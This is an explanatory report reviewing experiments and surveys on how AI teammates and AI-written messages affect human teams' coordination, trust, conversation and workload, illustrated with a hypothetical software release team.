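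Playing alone, the computer player collected 7.5 ingredients a round and the average person 6.4. Only 3% of people did better than the machine. If partners' solo scores simply added up, replacing a person with the machine would have raised a team's score by about 9%, from 12.8 to 13.9. But in the first round after the swap, these teams collected 8% less than teams that had kept both members. The gap halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the last, though even then the teams got no visible benefit from the stronger player. Over all six rounds, they collected about three fewer ingredients, or roughly 4% of what two average people would collect.

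Worse coordination may explain the lower scores. Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches, reports that players became worse at anticipating one another's moves and bumped into each other more often. They also trusted their team less and put in less effort, although their bonus depended on the whole team's score. Most (84%) preferred to play with a human partner. Lower effort alone could have reduced the scores, but it probably wouldn't have caused more collisions, so the collisions are fairly good evidence that anticipation suffered too.

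Some of the 8% loss may come from getting any new partner. In Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), Dell'Acqua acknowledges that a new human teammate also causes some disruption. Kogut argues that the machine caused more, because all-human teams that shared a screen with a mixed team also did worse in the first round after the swap. They contributed as much to their firm's loss as the mixed teams did. By his account, only a computer player affected neighbouring teams in this way.

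Something similar could happen in the release team. When the tester mentions a double charge in the chat, she knows from experience that the payments developer will look into it at once. But she doesn't know whether the team's agent will open a ticket, so she might open a duplicate or wait for one that never appears. Her uncertainty also affects the support writer, who uses the tickets to decide what to tell customers.

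Highly skilled teams did not suffer the fall in performance, and even collected slightly more after a computer player joined. Columbia Business School suggests that their routines made it easier to absorb the newcomer, and Kogut advises companies to start with their most skilled workers. This advice goes somewhat beyond the evidence, since the players had formed their routines in only six minutes of playing together. Skilled players may also have had more attention to spare for watching the machine, or may have moved more like it, which would make it easier to predict. In an office, the most skilled people often already have too many requests to answer.

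The computer player was a character in a Nintendo game. It couldn't speak, answer questions or explain its moves, so nobody in the experiment could ask it something instead of asking a colleague. The study therefore doesn't show that chatbots erode conversation in offices, although popular articles that cite it imply that it does.

Two other studies with games help separate an AI's skill from its teamwork. In *The best team player* (University of Newcastle, 2023), researchers matched an AI player's skill to that of the human players in a game like Pong. All-human teams still did better, and the researchers observed that people were better at understanding a partner and adjusting to them. *DeepMind's AI gamer is a better teammate than human players* (Lu, 2019) describes 30 AI players that DeepMind trained together on a capture-the-flag game. They outplayed people and worked successfully with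 human teammates. So an AI can be easy to play with if its developers train it for teamwork, but a character built to fill an empty seat in a party game may not be.

### Adopting the AI's words and priorities

An AI that talks can also influence what people say to each other when it is silent or absent. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2026) looked for this effect in two experiments, reported in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*.

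In the first study, 97 people, mostly students, used ChatGPT to answer five customer complaints, such as one about films that kept buffering. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to suggest either warm, sympathetic replies or formal ones that followed company guidelines. Each participant then spent about five minutes face to face with an interviewer, who didn't know which version they had used and asked how a customer service team should approach such complaints.

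Anyone who has just dealt with a complaint about buffering is likely to mention buffering, whichever chatbot they used. To allow for this, the researchers counted how many of a participant's spoken words had appeared in their own chatbot session and how many had appeared in the session of someone from the other group. "Sorry", for instance, appeared in 35 sessions with the sympathetic version and only three with the formal one. On average, an utterance shared 3.00 words with the participant's own session and 2.79 with the other person's. The difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02), but it is only about one extra word every five utterances.

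The second experiment put 69 people into 20 teams of three or four. On a 40-minute video call, each team tried to work out which arrangements of gems made a treasure chest cursed. A voice assistant called the "Puzzle Master" interrupted at fixed intervals. It gave half the teams useful hints and the other half misleading or irrelevant ones. Its voice was either an actor's or obviously robotic. The assistant was really a set of recordings that couldn't respond to anyone, so the experiment shows how people treat messages they believe come from an AI.

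Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned, as a hint should make them do. They also adopted its names for things, though how much depended on its voice and the quality of its hints. The first column of the table gives the sum of the paper's estimates for each kind of assistant.

| Assistant | Use of its names for the main objects | Agreement on strategy (survey) | Use of "we" and other signs of cohesion |
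|---|---|---|---|
| Human voice, helpful | Up 15 percentage points | About the same as with the helpful robotic voice | "We" was the most common pronoun |
| Human voice, unhelpful | Up 11 points | Lower | "We" was rare |
| Robotic voice, helpful | Up 6 points | About the same as with the helpful human voice | — |
| Robotic voice, unhelpful | No change | Higher | Strongest of the four |

Bad hints seem to have done more damage when they came in a human voice. Riedl and colleagues suggest that people easily treated an unhelpful robotic voice as an outsider, which brought them closer together, but found it harder to dismiss one that sounded human. In the five-week study by Nixon and colleagues, some students called their supportive AI team member an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man", and the teams that found their AI least helpful improved most in how they rated their own collaboration.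 The researchers suggest that these teams may also have bonded over coping with it.

The evidence for this pattern is thin. With only five teams for each kind of assistant, a comparison of any two kinds could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about two standard deviations. The analysis of strategy agreement also treated the 69 people as independent of each other, although people who have just spent 40 minutes on the same puzzle will tend to give similar answers. Neither experiment included anyone who worked without an AI, so they can't show whether the assistant left a team with a better or worse shared mental model than the team would have formed without one.

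Riedl and colleagues accept that a printed instruction sheet would probably also influence people's words, but they argue that a chatbot differs in scale and control, since a company can check every line of the sheet but not everything a chatbot writes. Sharing an AI's words can help a team. If the agent in the release team always writes "settled" for money that has reached the customer's bank, the support writer and the payments developer may stop misunderstanding each other. But people can also use the same word to mean different things. If the agent's summaries call the retry "payment recovery", all six may start saying it, while the designer thinks of a screen where customers recover a failed payment themselves. The team then sounds more aligned than it is, so nobody has a reason to ask what the others mean.

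The effect on attention may matter more in practice. On the Wednesday before the launch, an agent that posts three reminders about missing icons could get the team discussing icons instead of the double charge. Colleagues can distract each other this way too, but they can usually see when everyone else is worried about something more serious.

### Taking up the conversation

An AI can write a message in seconds, so it can easily write more than anybody else. Nia Nixon's group at the University of California, Irvine, tested how this affects the people in the conversation (*The Social Cost of an AI Teammate*, July 2026). *A Critical Analysis of "The Social Cost of an AI Teammate"* by the consultant Graffius (2026) describes the experiment and its weaknesses.

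The researchers compared 16 teams of two students and an AI with 17 teams of three students. Each team had 18 minutes in a text chat to discuss a moral dilemma about a mountain rescue, and received new information partway through. The AI took part under the name "Clever Lamarr". It ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and now outdated model, and could write at most a few dozen words at a time.

Software then scored everyone's messages, including the AI's, on how much they contributed, how much they responded to what others had written, and how much new information they contained. The AI talked the most and repeated itself the most, and its messages contained the least new information. Students in teams with the AI responded less to each other than students in all-human teams, and felt less belonging and lower status in the group. The more the AI dominated the chat, the less valued they felt.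 These differences appeared almost immediately.

The comparison is flawed because, as Graffius points out, adding the AI also removed a person. In a team of three students, each has two others to respond to, but in a mixed team each has only one. Suppose a student answers ten messages in a session and divides the answers equally between teammates. In the all-human team, all ten answers go to other students, but in the mixed team five go to the AI. The students in the mixed team then answer each other half as much, even if the AI is no more talkative than the person it replaced. The researchers tried to allow for this by calculating scores per student, but a smaller human group also changes who speaks and who gets attention. Testing teams of two students without an AI and teams of three students with one would help to separate the effect of the AI from the effect of having fewer students.

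The researchers also did not vary how much the AI talked, so students who felt undervalued may have fallen silent for other reasons and left the AI to fill the gap. With 33 teams, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of about one standard deviation, between the two kinds of team. When a study this small finds a difference, its estimate is more likely than usual to be too large. Only three of the students who worked with the AI were men.

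An earlier experiment by the same group had more than twice as many teams and a different result. In *Read the Room or Lead the Room*, Choi, Samadi and colleagues (2025) put 179 students into 37 all-human teams of three and 37 teams of two students and an AI, this time based on GPT-4. Each team had 20 minutes to rank 15 items, such as matches and a compass, by how useful they would be after a crash landing.

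The AI behaved much as it did in the later experiment. Its messages were repetitive, added little, and were nearly three times as long as the students', although the researchers had told it to keep them short. But the students were no less responsive to their teammates, human or AI, than students in all-human teams. They also used more social language. Choi and colleagues interpret this as a division of labour in which the AI pushed the task forward and the people looked after the social side. Students in mixed teams sent fewer messages, about 17 each compared with 22, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

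The two experiments differed in the model, the task and the AI's instructions, any of which could explain the different reactions. People ranking a list of items have something to do together even when the AI keeps talking, whereas a moral dilemma involves little except discussion. The measures also differ from what people usually mean by sociability. Choi and colleagues counted social words in individual messages, and treating thousands of messages from 74 teams as separate observations makes a difference look more certain than it is. By contrast, Ju and Aral found that social and emotional messages made up a smaller share of the conversation when people had an AI partner.

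Other experiments give some support to the idea of crowding out. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), team members steered a craft together, each controlling a different part. In mixed human-AI teams, the AI that controlled the thrust spoke more often and for longer than the people. People in all-human teams talked more than people in mixed teams, especially when the task became difficult. The paper suggests that the reduced communication contributed to the mixed teams' lower performance, though people may also have talked less because their team was doing badly. In *Coordinating Minds*, a randomised trial with undergraduates, students in all-human teams reported more mutual learning and said more often that the group had considered everyone's ideas.

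A simple remedy is to limit how much the AI writes. In the five-week study, Nixon and colleagues limited their AI to about 30% of the turns. That is slightly more than an equal share, since most teams had three students, but far less than it could have written. However, people may give a quiet AI lower ratings. The students in that study rated it as more helpful in the weeks when it contributed more. A developer who adjusts an agent to get better ratings could therefore make it more talkative. If the July 2026 experiment is right, its users would then feel less valued by their team without connecting that feeling to how much the AI writes.

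### Losing the reason to take turns

People also coordinate by giving way to each other. For example, the tester lets the designer have the only old phone this morning and expects to have it tomorrow. An AI can weaken this habit by preventing the trouble that arises when neither person gives way. In *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025) studied this with 120 pairs of people.

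Each pair steered two cars towards each other on a single-lane road. Both drivers wanted to reach the far end as fast as possible, but a car that left the road to let the other pass lost three quarters of its speed. Economists call this the game of chicken. A driver who goes straight through gets a benefit b, and a driver who swerves loses c, which is smaller than b. If both go straight, they crash and get nothing. The table shows what one driver gets if b is 10 and c is 4.

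| | The other driver goes straight | The other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 | 10 |
| You swerve | 6 | 6 |

A driver does best to swerve if the other keeps straight on, and to keep straight on if the other swerves. Over many rounds, the fairest solution is to take turns. Each driver then gets 10 half the time and 6 the other half, an average of 8, or b − c/2. But one driver has to swerve first, without knowing whether the other will swerve in return.

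Some pairs had an assistance system that steered a car off the road just before a collision. This could discourage turn-taking. Suppose the system makes both cars swerve whenever neither driver gives way, so that each gets 6 instead of 0. Going straight is then at least as good as swerving, whatever the other driver does. If both drivers go straight for this reason, each gets 6 in every round, which is less than the 8 they could get by taking turns.

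The results fit this reasoning. Pairs with the assistance had fewer collisions and performed better overall, but they reciprocated less. Half of the pairs drove real robot cars by remote control and the other half drove virtual ones. Half of all pairs could also send each other messages. Drivers of real cars communicated more effectively and took turns more, but this advantage shrank when they had the assistance. Messages helped mainly when the cars were real and the drivers did all the steering themselves.

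With three such choices, only 15 pairs experienced each combination, so the results for particular combinations are less certain than the overall effect of the assistance. The system was also simple driving software that served each driver separately rather than as a member of the pair, and it couldn't use language to help them agree. The drivers' interests were partly opposed, more like those of two managers who want the same developer next week than those of a payments developer and a tester who both want the release to work.

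Still, offices have comparable safety nets. Suppose the app developer and the payments developer both need to change the same file. Without help, one waits while the other goes first and then explains what has changed. If an AI can combine their changes automatically, both can go ahead. They avoid a conflict and save a morning, but neither has to explain anything, and the combined code may run without errors but charge a customer twice. Shirado and colleagues point to earlier research in which automation helped people coordinate when it supported their decisions instead of making decisions for them. A tool that warned both developers about the overlap and let them resolve it would still give them a reason to talk.

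### Which effects practice or better models might remove

Most of these experiments brought together people who had no shared history and no reason to care about working well together in the future, which could exaggerate the disturbance. Members of an established team have their own habits and are unlikely to stop answering each other because a new agent sends a lot of messages. They can also change the agent's settings or remove it, which the students couldn't do. But an established team has far more transactive memory to lose.

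People can learn to anticipate an AI. The teams in the cooking game took only six one-minute rounds to catch up. Learning to anticipate an agent that can write, schedule meetings and open tickets will probably take longer, because it can do far more things than a game character. The agent may also change just as the team has got used to it, if its developer replaces the underlying model or a colleague rewrites its instructions. In the five-week study, the students' opinions of the AI followed what it had done in each session, not how much they had trusted AI beforehand. Nixon and colleagues advise people who run such agents to record every change to the agents.

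Repetitive, empty messages are a weakness of particular models and settings, and newer models may do much better. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes a November test in which a team has to choose between two landing sites, Alpha and Bravo. Only the ground liaison knows that floodwater has covered part of Bravo's runway. Google's Gemini 4 Argon at first leaned towards Bravo, as the others did. When it asked whether anyone had concerns, the liaison replied without mentioning the flood. Argon then asked the liaison directly about private updates on the runways, the liaison reported the flood, and the team switched to Alpha. The model passed all six runs.

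This is a hidden profile, like the release team's choice of launch date. An agent that asked that team a similar question might get the tester to mention the freezing phones. Six runs of one task can't show how colleagues would feel about an AI that questions them in front of the others, or whether they would keep answering it. A more useful AI could also draw more of the conversation towards itself, because its messages would be more worth answering. The students in the Irvine experiment may have answered each other less because the AI was tedious, in which case better models will fix the problem. But if the cause was that anyone who talks a lot takes up attention, better models could make it worse.

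People will probably also keep adopting an AI's words as models improve. In the treasure experiment, teams adopted the most terms from the assistant that was helpful and sounded human, which is the kind of assistant developers are trying to build. Whether this does harm will depend on how often the AI describes the work incorrectly and whether people still notice.

Turn-taking may suffer most as the AI improves. The more reliably an AI prevents collisions, the less reason people have to give way, and the sooner they would learn this from experience. Drivers whose assistance system often failed would have to keep watching each other. In the release team, the two developers would learn after a few safe merges that they needn't warn each other before changing the same file. They would probably be right almost every time, but would learn from a customer when they were wrong.

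## Whether AI-written messages and documents serve the colleagues who receive them

Much of the AI-written text in an office reaches people under a colleague's name. In the release team, the support writer's announcement, the app developer's handover note and the product manager's launch plan could all be partly written by AI without the readers knowing. This AI-mediated communication usually saves the sender time. Readers also benefit if the text is clearer than the sender could have made it, but they may lose information they used to get from the way a colleague wrote.

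### What a message shows besides its content

The app developer's own words revealed that he had taken the product manager's "text freeze" for a freeze on code. If he had asked an AI for a quick, friendly reply, it might have written, "Thanks, I'll have everything ready by Wednesday." That would read better but hide his mistake. A reply is much weaker evidence that the sender understood the message if an AI could have written it even when the sender understood nothing.

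Readers also judge how much effort the sender made. A three-page handover note used to mean that somebody had spent an hour thinking about it, but now they may have spent only a minute on a request to an AI. *Queue & AI* (2026), a mathematical model of work that passes from person to person, points out that AI changes the usual signs of quality, such as clear writing, and so makes good work harder to recognise. Some senders try to restore the signs of effort. *The Fabricated Front* (2026) quotes a worker who edits AI-generated reports before sending them to colleagues. He removes filler and words he wouldn't use, and may add a grammatical error "just so that my colleagues know I'm human".

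If both colleagues use AI to communicate, they may learn very little about each other. *‘It’s just his AI and my AI going back and forth’* (Munis, 2026) describes an employee who couldn't understand a message from her boss and suspected AI had written it. She asked her own AI what it meant, and it offered to draft a reply. She felt she couldn't work out how to deal with her boss because the two AIs were having the conversation. The story comes from an executive at Skillsoft, which sells AI tools for practising such conversations, so it only illustrates the problem.

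A message also commits its sender to what it says. When the tester writes that the payment screen is safe to launch, her colleagues expect her to explain herself if it isn't. *What Makes a Great Co-Worker in an AI-Native Workplace?* (Choudhuri, Meijer and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,534 Microsoft employees about what they considered good and bad practice when a coworker uses AI on work that reaches them. Of the roughly 990 respondents included in the percentages, 64% expected the sender to have read and checked the work, and 22% expected the sender to understand it well enough to explain it and answer for it. People volunteered these points in their own words, so more would probably agree if asked directly. One respondent described a coworker who used AI to summarise the respondent's document, then asked the respondent whether the summary was correct.

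### Actual and suspected use

Readers often can't tell whether an AI helped with a message, so their reaction depends partly on what they suspect. *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) examines actual and suspected use separately. The study used an older form of AI, the short ready-made replies that messaging apps suggest. In the first experiment, 219 pairs of online workers discussed a policy question in a chat for about seven minutes. The researchers randomly chose who would see suggested replies, and nobody knew which of their partner's messages were suggestions.

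People who could use AI suggestions sent about 10% more messages a minute. Partners rated people who used more suggestions as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But people who believed their partner used many suggestions rated the partner as less cooperative and more dominant, and felt less close to them, regardless of how many the partner actually used. These beliefs correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22).

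The finding about actual use is stronger because participants were randomly assigned to have the suggestions or not. The finding about suspicion is only a correlation, and people may have suspected AI because they already found their partner cold. It is also unclear how much warmer the conversations became. In a second experiment with 291 pairs, Google's suggestions did not make the language clearly more positive than in pairs without suggestions, although deliberately negative suggestions made it more negative. Suggested replies are a few words long, whereas today's AI systems write whole messages, so readers now have much more AI-written text to react to.

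People can easily suspect the wrong colleague of using AI. In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) had 786 people work in three-member text chats, some of which included AI members that the researchers had not announced. Participants identified an AI teammate as AI 32% of the time, but they also took a human teammate for an AI 28% of the time, and the difference could be due to chance. They relied on signs such as speed and fluency, which were poor guides. A developer who replies quickly and fluently might therefore lose some of her colleagues' trust without ever using AI. However, the teammates in this study were strangers, and colleagues who have read each other's messages for years can probably notice a sudden change in style.

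### How colleagues judge people who use AI

In other experiments, researchers told people that an AI had helped. According to USC Marshall, Peter Cardon's business school, he and Anthony Coman showed 1,100 people emails from a manager with the AI-written or AI-edited passages highlighted. The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* (2025) reports that AI made the emails look more professional, but managers who used a medium or high amount of it for routine messages risked seeming less trustworthy. People were more lenient about their own use, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. They rated it about the same whether they imagined a little AI help or a lot, but minded when a supervisor used larger amounts.

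The highlighting probably exaggerates the effect, since nobody marks the AI-written parts of a real email. In another study, Coman and Cardon used AI to write a correction, a congratulation and an apology. Professionals who didn't know this liked all three, according to the University of Florida. Once the researchers revealed that an AI had written the messages, people found all the ChatGPT versions, and one from a Google tool, less sincere and caring. The words had not changed, so the readers must have been reacting to what they now believed about the sender.

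People object more to using AI for an apology than for a schedule. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes research by Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025), in which people criticised the use of AI for social tasks much more than for practical ones such as writing code or organising schedules. The researchers explain that somebody who uses AI for a social task seems to care less about what the task represents. In the Microsoft survey, 6% of the answers were objections to handing personal communication to an AI or using AI on coworkers, for example to rank them. One respondent said that in a retirement note, the sender's attention is part of the message.

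But people also think less of those who use AI for practical work. In four preregistered experiments with 4,439 people, reported in *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI*, Reif, Larrick and Soll (2025) found that people who use AI at work expect others to see them as less competent and less motivated, and that others do see them that way. According to *Should You Tell Your Colleagues You Use AI?*, a podcast page from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, people judged AI users more harshly than those who got help from a colleague or from other software.

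The review *Human 2.0?* concludes that people object less to AI itself than to the sender handing over personal effort. This common explanation is incomplete, because asking a colleague for help also hands over some of the work but doesn't look as bad. Perhaps people count the asking as effort. If so, users of a private AI assistant look lazy because they avoid the awkwardness of asking, which is the assistant's main attraction.

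Colleagues may judge people who use AI to be less competent even when their work is no worse. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), Acar, Gai and colleagues asked 1,026 engineers to evaluate the same piece of code. Reviewers who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. This penalty was larger for women and older workers.

The largest set of experiments is reported in *The Transparency Dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025). In all 13, people had less trust in someone who disclosed AI use than in someone who didn't. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) reports that students' trust fell by 16% when a professor had used AI for grading, and clients' trust fell by 20% when a graphic designer had used it. Trust fell even when people said that they had used AI only for proofreading, or that a human had reviewed the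 result. Schilke and Reimann think that AI use makes work seem less legitimate because people still expect human effort in it.

In most of these experiments, people knew little about the person they judged except the work and whether an AI had helped. The payments developer's colleagues have three years of other evidence about her, so one AI-written email would probably change their opinion of her much less.

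### Whether the penalty shrinks as AI becomes normal

Several of the same studies suggest that people who use AI are more forgiving when others use it. *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), an earlier poster, reports that people who didn't use AI hired AI users less often in the hiring task. The University of Florida reports that professionals who often use AI tend to view AI-assisted writing more positively. Schilke and Reimann found a smaller loss of trust among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but the loss did not disappear, and they are not certain it will.

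*Where AI Use Is Normalized* (November 2026) tested whether professional code reviewers judge authors more harshly for using AI. Of these reviewers, 97.8% used AI to write code and more than 80% used it to review code. Each code change came with a note naming a human author, and some notes also disclosed that an AI had assisted. The disclosure had no detectable effect on how reviewers judged the author, and the margin of error rules out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues had found. The author's seniority did bias the same reviewers, which suggests that the study could have detected a similar bias against AI users.

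*Where AI Use Is Normalized* notes that in Gai's research, reviewers who had adopted AI imposed almost no penalty (0.02 standard deviations). The overall penalty came from the other reviewers, at a time when only 41% had adopted AI. If the difference depends on experience with AI, the penalty should fade in teams where everyone uses it.

Two other studies found that people penalize others for using AI. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), participants gave up some of their own money to punish peers for using a language model, and punished heavier users more. The industry research from Atlassian that Chow and colleagues cite found that employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project if the colleague disclosed AI use, even when the quality of the work was the same. The size of this penalty depended on the company's culture around AI.

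*Inspired or entitled?*, published in October 2026, argues that as AI becomes standard, colleagues learn less about a person from knowing that they use it, and that colleagues also respond to what the person produces with it. That seems likely for code, which a reviewer can read and run, but less likely for an apology or a word of praise. The recipient can't test either one, and the sender's effort is a large part of what makes the message worth having. So the penalty for using AI may last years longer for thank-you notes than for code.

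### Telling colleagues or keeping quiet

While colleagues still penalize AI use, disclosing it lowers their trust in the user. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, warn that staying silent can be worse, since trust fell furthest when somebody else exposed the use.

A calculation shows why many people still don't disclose their AI use. Suppose disclosure lowers a colleague's trust by 10 points out of 100, and being found out lowers it by 15. Concealment then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of being found out is below two thirds. A freelancer who sends a client a single report can expect that chance to be much lower. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) reports that many workers conceal their AI use, and suggests that freelancers have particular reason to, because public reviews and scores determine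 whether they get more work.

The risk of staying silent about using AI adds up for people who work together every day. If the app developer has a 10% chance of giving himself away each week, he has about a 69% chance of doing so within 11 weeks. By then silence is the worse choice, and his colleagues might also resent that he kept it up for so long. But people tend to decide one message at a time, when the risk is small.

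Disclosure doesn't fully restore trust, even when it is honest. In the experiment on punishment, participants punished people who reported their own low AI use more harshly than people whose low use was observable, apparently because they suspected the first group of understating it. Schilke and Reimann found that disclosure lowered trust whether it was mandatory or voluntary, so a company can't remove the penalty just by requiring everyone to disclose.

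Staying silent about AI use also harms the team. The tester can't tell which code to check most carefully. And if everyone hides their AI use, each person keeps underestimating how common it is, which may slow the change in attitudes that would make hiding it unnecessary.

Recipients disagree about what senders should tell them. In 12% of the answers to the Microsoft survey, respondents wanted senders to disclose that they had used AI and how much. In 5%, they said that AI use needed no special disclosure, or that the real lapse was failing to use AI or to share good ways of using it. In another 5%, they wanted to know what the sender had checked. This is the most useful information for the tester, because she knows where to start if the sender writes, "I tested this with two cards but not with an expired one." A warning alone can make matters worse. Fourteen respondents complained about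 colleagues who sent AI-generated material with a request to verify it, and one called this subcontracting the work.

### Work that moves to the reader

Workslop is AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves colleagues to interpret, correct or redo it. The best-known figures come from BetterUp's online survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers, conducted with the Stanford Social Media Lab in August and September 2025. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* presents them next to an advertisement for the company's own remedy. The research paper *Workslop* gives slightly different results for 962 people, and probably uses most of the same answers. In November 2026, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reported an independent measurement from a survey of employees at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers.

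| | BetterUp | *Workslop* | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,150 US desk workers | 962 US desk workers | 299 JetBrains employees |
| What they received from colleagues | Workslop (40%, in the last month) | Workslop (38%) | Material they suspected was AI-generated (55%) |
| Time it cost | 1 hour 56 minutes per incident | 3.4 hours a month | 1.6 hours a week |
| Sent some workslop themselves | 53% | 52.7% | — |

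The surveys consistently show that the problem is common, but their estimates of the time lost are doubtful. If each piece of workslop takes nearly two hours to deal with and the total is 3.4 hours a month, recipients get fewer than two pieces a month. BetterUp also estimates that workslop makes up 15.4% of the work people receive. Together, these figures imply that recipients get only about 11 pieces of work a month from colleagues, which seems very low.

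A bigger problem with BetterUp's estimate of the financial cost, $9 million a year for an organisation of 10,000 people, is that it counts the full two hours spent on each incident. One of the researchers, Liebscher, told AB magazine that this was only about 20 minutes more than people would have spent if the sender hadn't used AI. People also had to sort out confusing memos from colleagues before AI. If only the additional 20 minutes count, the same calculation gives about $1.5 million.

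That estimate may be too low, because the 20 minutes are right only if the sender would have produced the same document without AI. Someone who can generate a ten-page report in a minute may send one when they would otherwise have sent three lines or nothing. In that case, the readers lose the whole two hours because of the AI.

The JetBrains figure is about seven hours a month, twice the figure in the American survey. But the question covered anything people suspected an AI had generated, good or bad, and people are poor at telling whether an AI produced something. Team leads handled such material more often than others (73% against 50%) but didn't report more benefit from AI. This fits the worry that AI shifts work to the people whose job is to check what others produce.

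The same survey shows why people keep using AI despite this. Technical staff who evaluated the company's two coding agents mostly said the agent had saved them time that week, typically about 10 hours. That is far more than the 1.6 hours spent on colleagues' material. Both figures are people's own estimates, though, and the estimated saving could be much too high. Agarwal and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which developers took 19% longer with AI tools but thought they had been faster.

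Workslop also affects how people see the sender. In BetterUp's survey, half of the recipients thought the sender less capable than before, 42% thought them less trustworthy, and 32% were less keen to work with them again or, in BetterUp's stronger wording, didn't want to. *Workslop* found that people sent more of it if they trusted AI a lot, had little say in how they used it, worked for organisations that encouraged AI use, or didn't feel safe to speak up at work. These are only correlations, but they suggest that pressure from employers may be part of the cause. One respondent in the Microsoft survey admitted to dumping work into an AI "because they tell me to".

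### One document, counted in minutes

Suppose the product manager saves 40 minutes by asking an AI to turn her notes into a launch plan. The plan is long and doesn't make clear which decisions are final, so the designer, the two developers and the tester each need 15 minutes more to understand it than they would have needed for a plan she wrote herself. They lose 60 minutes in total, which leaves the team 20 minutes worse off. If asked, the product manager would still truthfully say that AI saves her time.

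The table shows how the result changes if she sends the plan to fewer people or uses 15 of the minutes she saved to shorten it.

| What she does | She saves | Each reader | Readers | The team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the AI's version as it is | 40 minutes | Loses 15 | 4 | Loses 20 |
| Sends it to the tester only | 40 minutes | Loses 15 | 1 | Gains 25 |
| Cuts it first | 25 minutes | Loses 5 | 4 | Gains 5 |
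| Cuts it until it is clearer than her own version would have been | 25 minutes | Gains 5 | 4 | Gains 45 |

Careful editing is more valuable when a document has more readers. A rough draft may be better for both writer and reader in a message to one colleague, but if an announcement to 200 people wastes just 15 seconds of each reader's time, the total loss is 50 minutes.

Mistakes that nobody notices at first can change the result again. Suppose one in ten of these plans contains an error that the product manager would not have made herself and that takes the team two hours to fix. This adds 12 minutes to the average time spent on a plan, turning the five-minute gain in the third row into a seven-minute loss. *Queue & AI* makes the more general point that adding up the average time saved on each task overstates what an organisation gains if some of the work has only moved to a later stage.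 It recommends that researchers report the whole spread of times, including later rework, because a good average can conceal a few errors that take a long time to fix.

In the Microsoft survey, 19% of the answers were complaints about work that senders had passed on in this way. Some of the complaints were about messages rather than documents. One person found it insulting when a colleague put their question to an AI and sent back the answer, because the person had already asked an AI themselves.

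### When AI makes a message easier to understand

The situation in the last row of the table can happen because many people know much more than they can easily explain. One respondent in the Microsoft survey recalled that, before AI, the most valuable people in the company were sometimes those who could get the right information across to different audiences, rather than those who knew the most. About 5% of the answers named clearer communication or a wider reach as good reasons to use AI, provided the sender could still judge the result. If an AI helps the payments developer explain the bank's rules in words the designer understands, the developer's knowledge becomes more useful to the whole team.

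Help with language may matter even more to people who work in a second language. Suppose the designer is one of them. He sees exactly what is wrong with the payments developer's confirmation step, but his message sounds blunter than he intends. An AI can correct the grammar and tone without changing his argument, so the developer can respond to it instead of wondering whether he is annoyed. Because he did the thinking, the message is still good evidence that he understood her proposal. The main risk is that the AI changes his meaning without him noticing, and this risk is greatest for people who find the language hardest.

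Studies of trust suggest that readers may often benefit from AI writing even if they dislike the idea of it. Coman and Cardon's participants found managers' AI-assisted emails professional, and people liked an AI-written congratulation and apology until they learned that AI had written them. In Hohenstein and colleagues' experiment, partners got on better with people who used more AI suggestions. But better style doesn't guarantee better content. A Microsoft employee wrote that colleagues' technical designs had gone "from babblespeak with poor grammar to babblespeak with better grammar".

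### Summaries and meeting notes

People also use AI to read what colleagues send them. When the product manager returns from a day off, a summary of the team channel may let her catch up on 140 messages in two minutes. Users in the company trial of Microsoft's Copilot spent less time reading email but replied to about as many conversations. This doesn't show whether they correctly understood what they had skipped when they replied. Respondents in the Microsoft survey also saw a benefit for others, and one was glad that colleagues used AI to identify the themes of complicated emails and recorded calls.

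A summary can be accurate and still leave out what one reader needs. An AI summarising the day's decisions could reasonably drop the payments developer's remark that the app will retry a failed card after three days, because it may look like a technical detail. The support writer would have seen that it made her help page wrong. If the six people each read a private summary instead of the channel, they may also get slightly different accounts, and none of them can assume that the others know what they know.

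The main worry with meeting notes is that the AI will leave out a task or assign it to the wrong person. *The Fabricated Front* quotes a project lead at a software company who warned that an AI note-taker could miss delegated tasks. For example, the support writer might agree in the Wednesday call to rewrite the help page once the team has settled the retry. If the notes list the task without her name, the designer may think nobody has taken it on, and if they list it under the tester's name, the tester may do it too.

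*The Fabricated Front* also describes a feedback loop in which some people stop coming to the meeting because the notes exist, which leaves fewer people who can correct the notes. Suppose each person who attended has an even chance of noticing a missing task, independently of the others. The chance that nobody notices is about 3% if five people attended, but 25% if only two did, and more people depend on the notes in the second case.

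These workers' accounts don't measure how often AI notes are wrong or how many people skip meetings because of them. In the Copilot trial, regular users spent about as much time in video meetings as they would have without it, which is some reassurance about attendance. But most of a user's close colleagues didn't have Copilot, so people had less reason to expect good notes from a meeting they missed. People could also have skipped some meetings and attended others without changing their total hours.

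Even when many people attend a meeting, they may not catch omissions in the AI-written notes that affect absent colleagues. If the team assigns a task to an app developer who isn't there, everyone on the call already knows it is his and has little reason to check that the notes include it. Only the developer needs the notes to learn about the task, and he can't tell if it is missing.

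## Designs meant to keep teams coordinated

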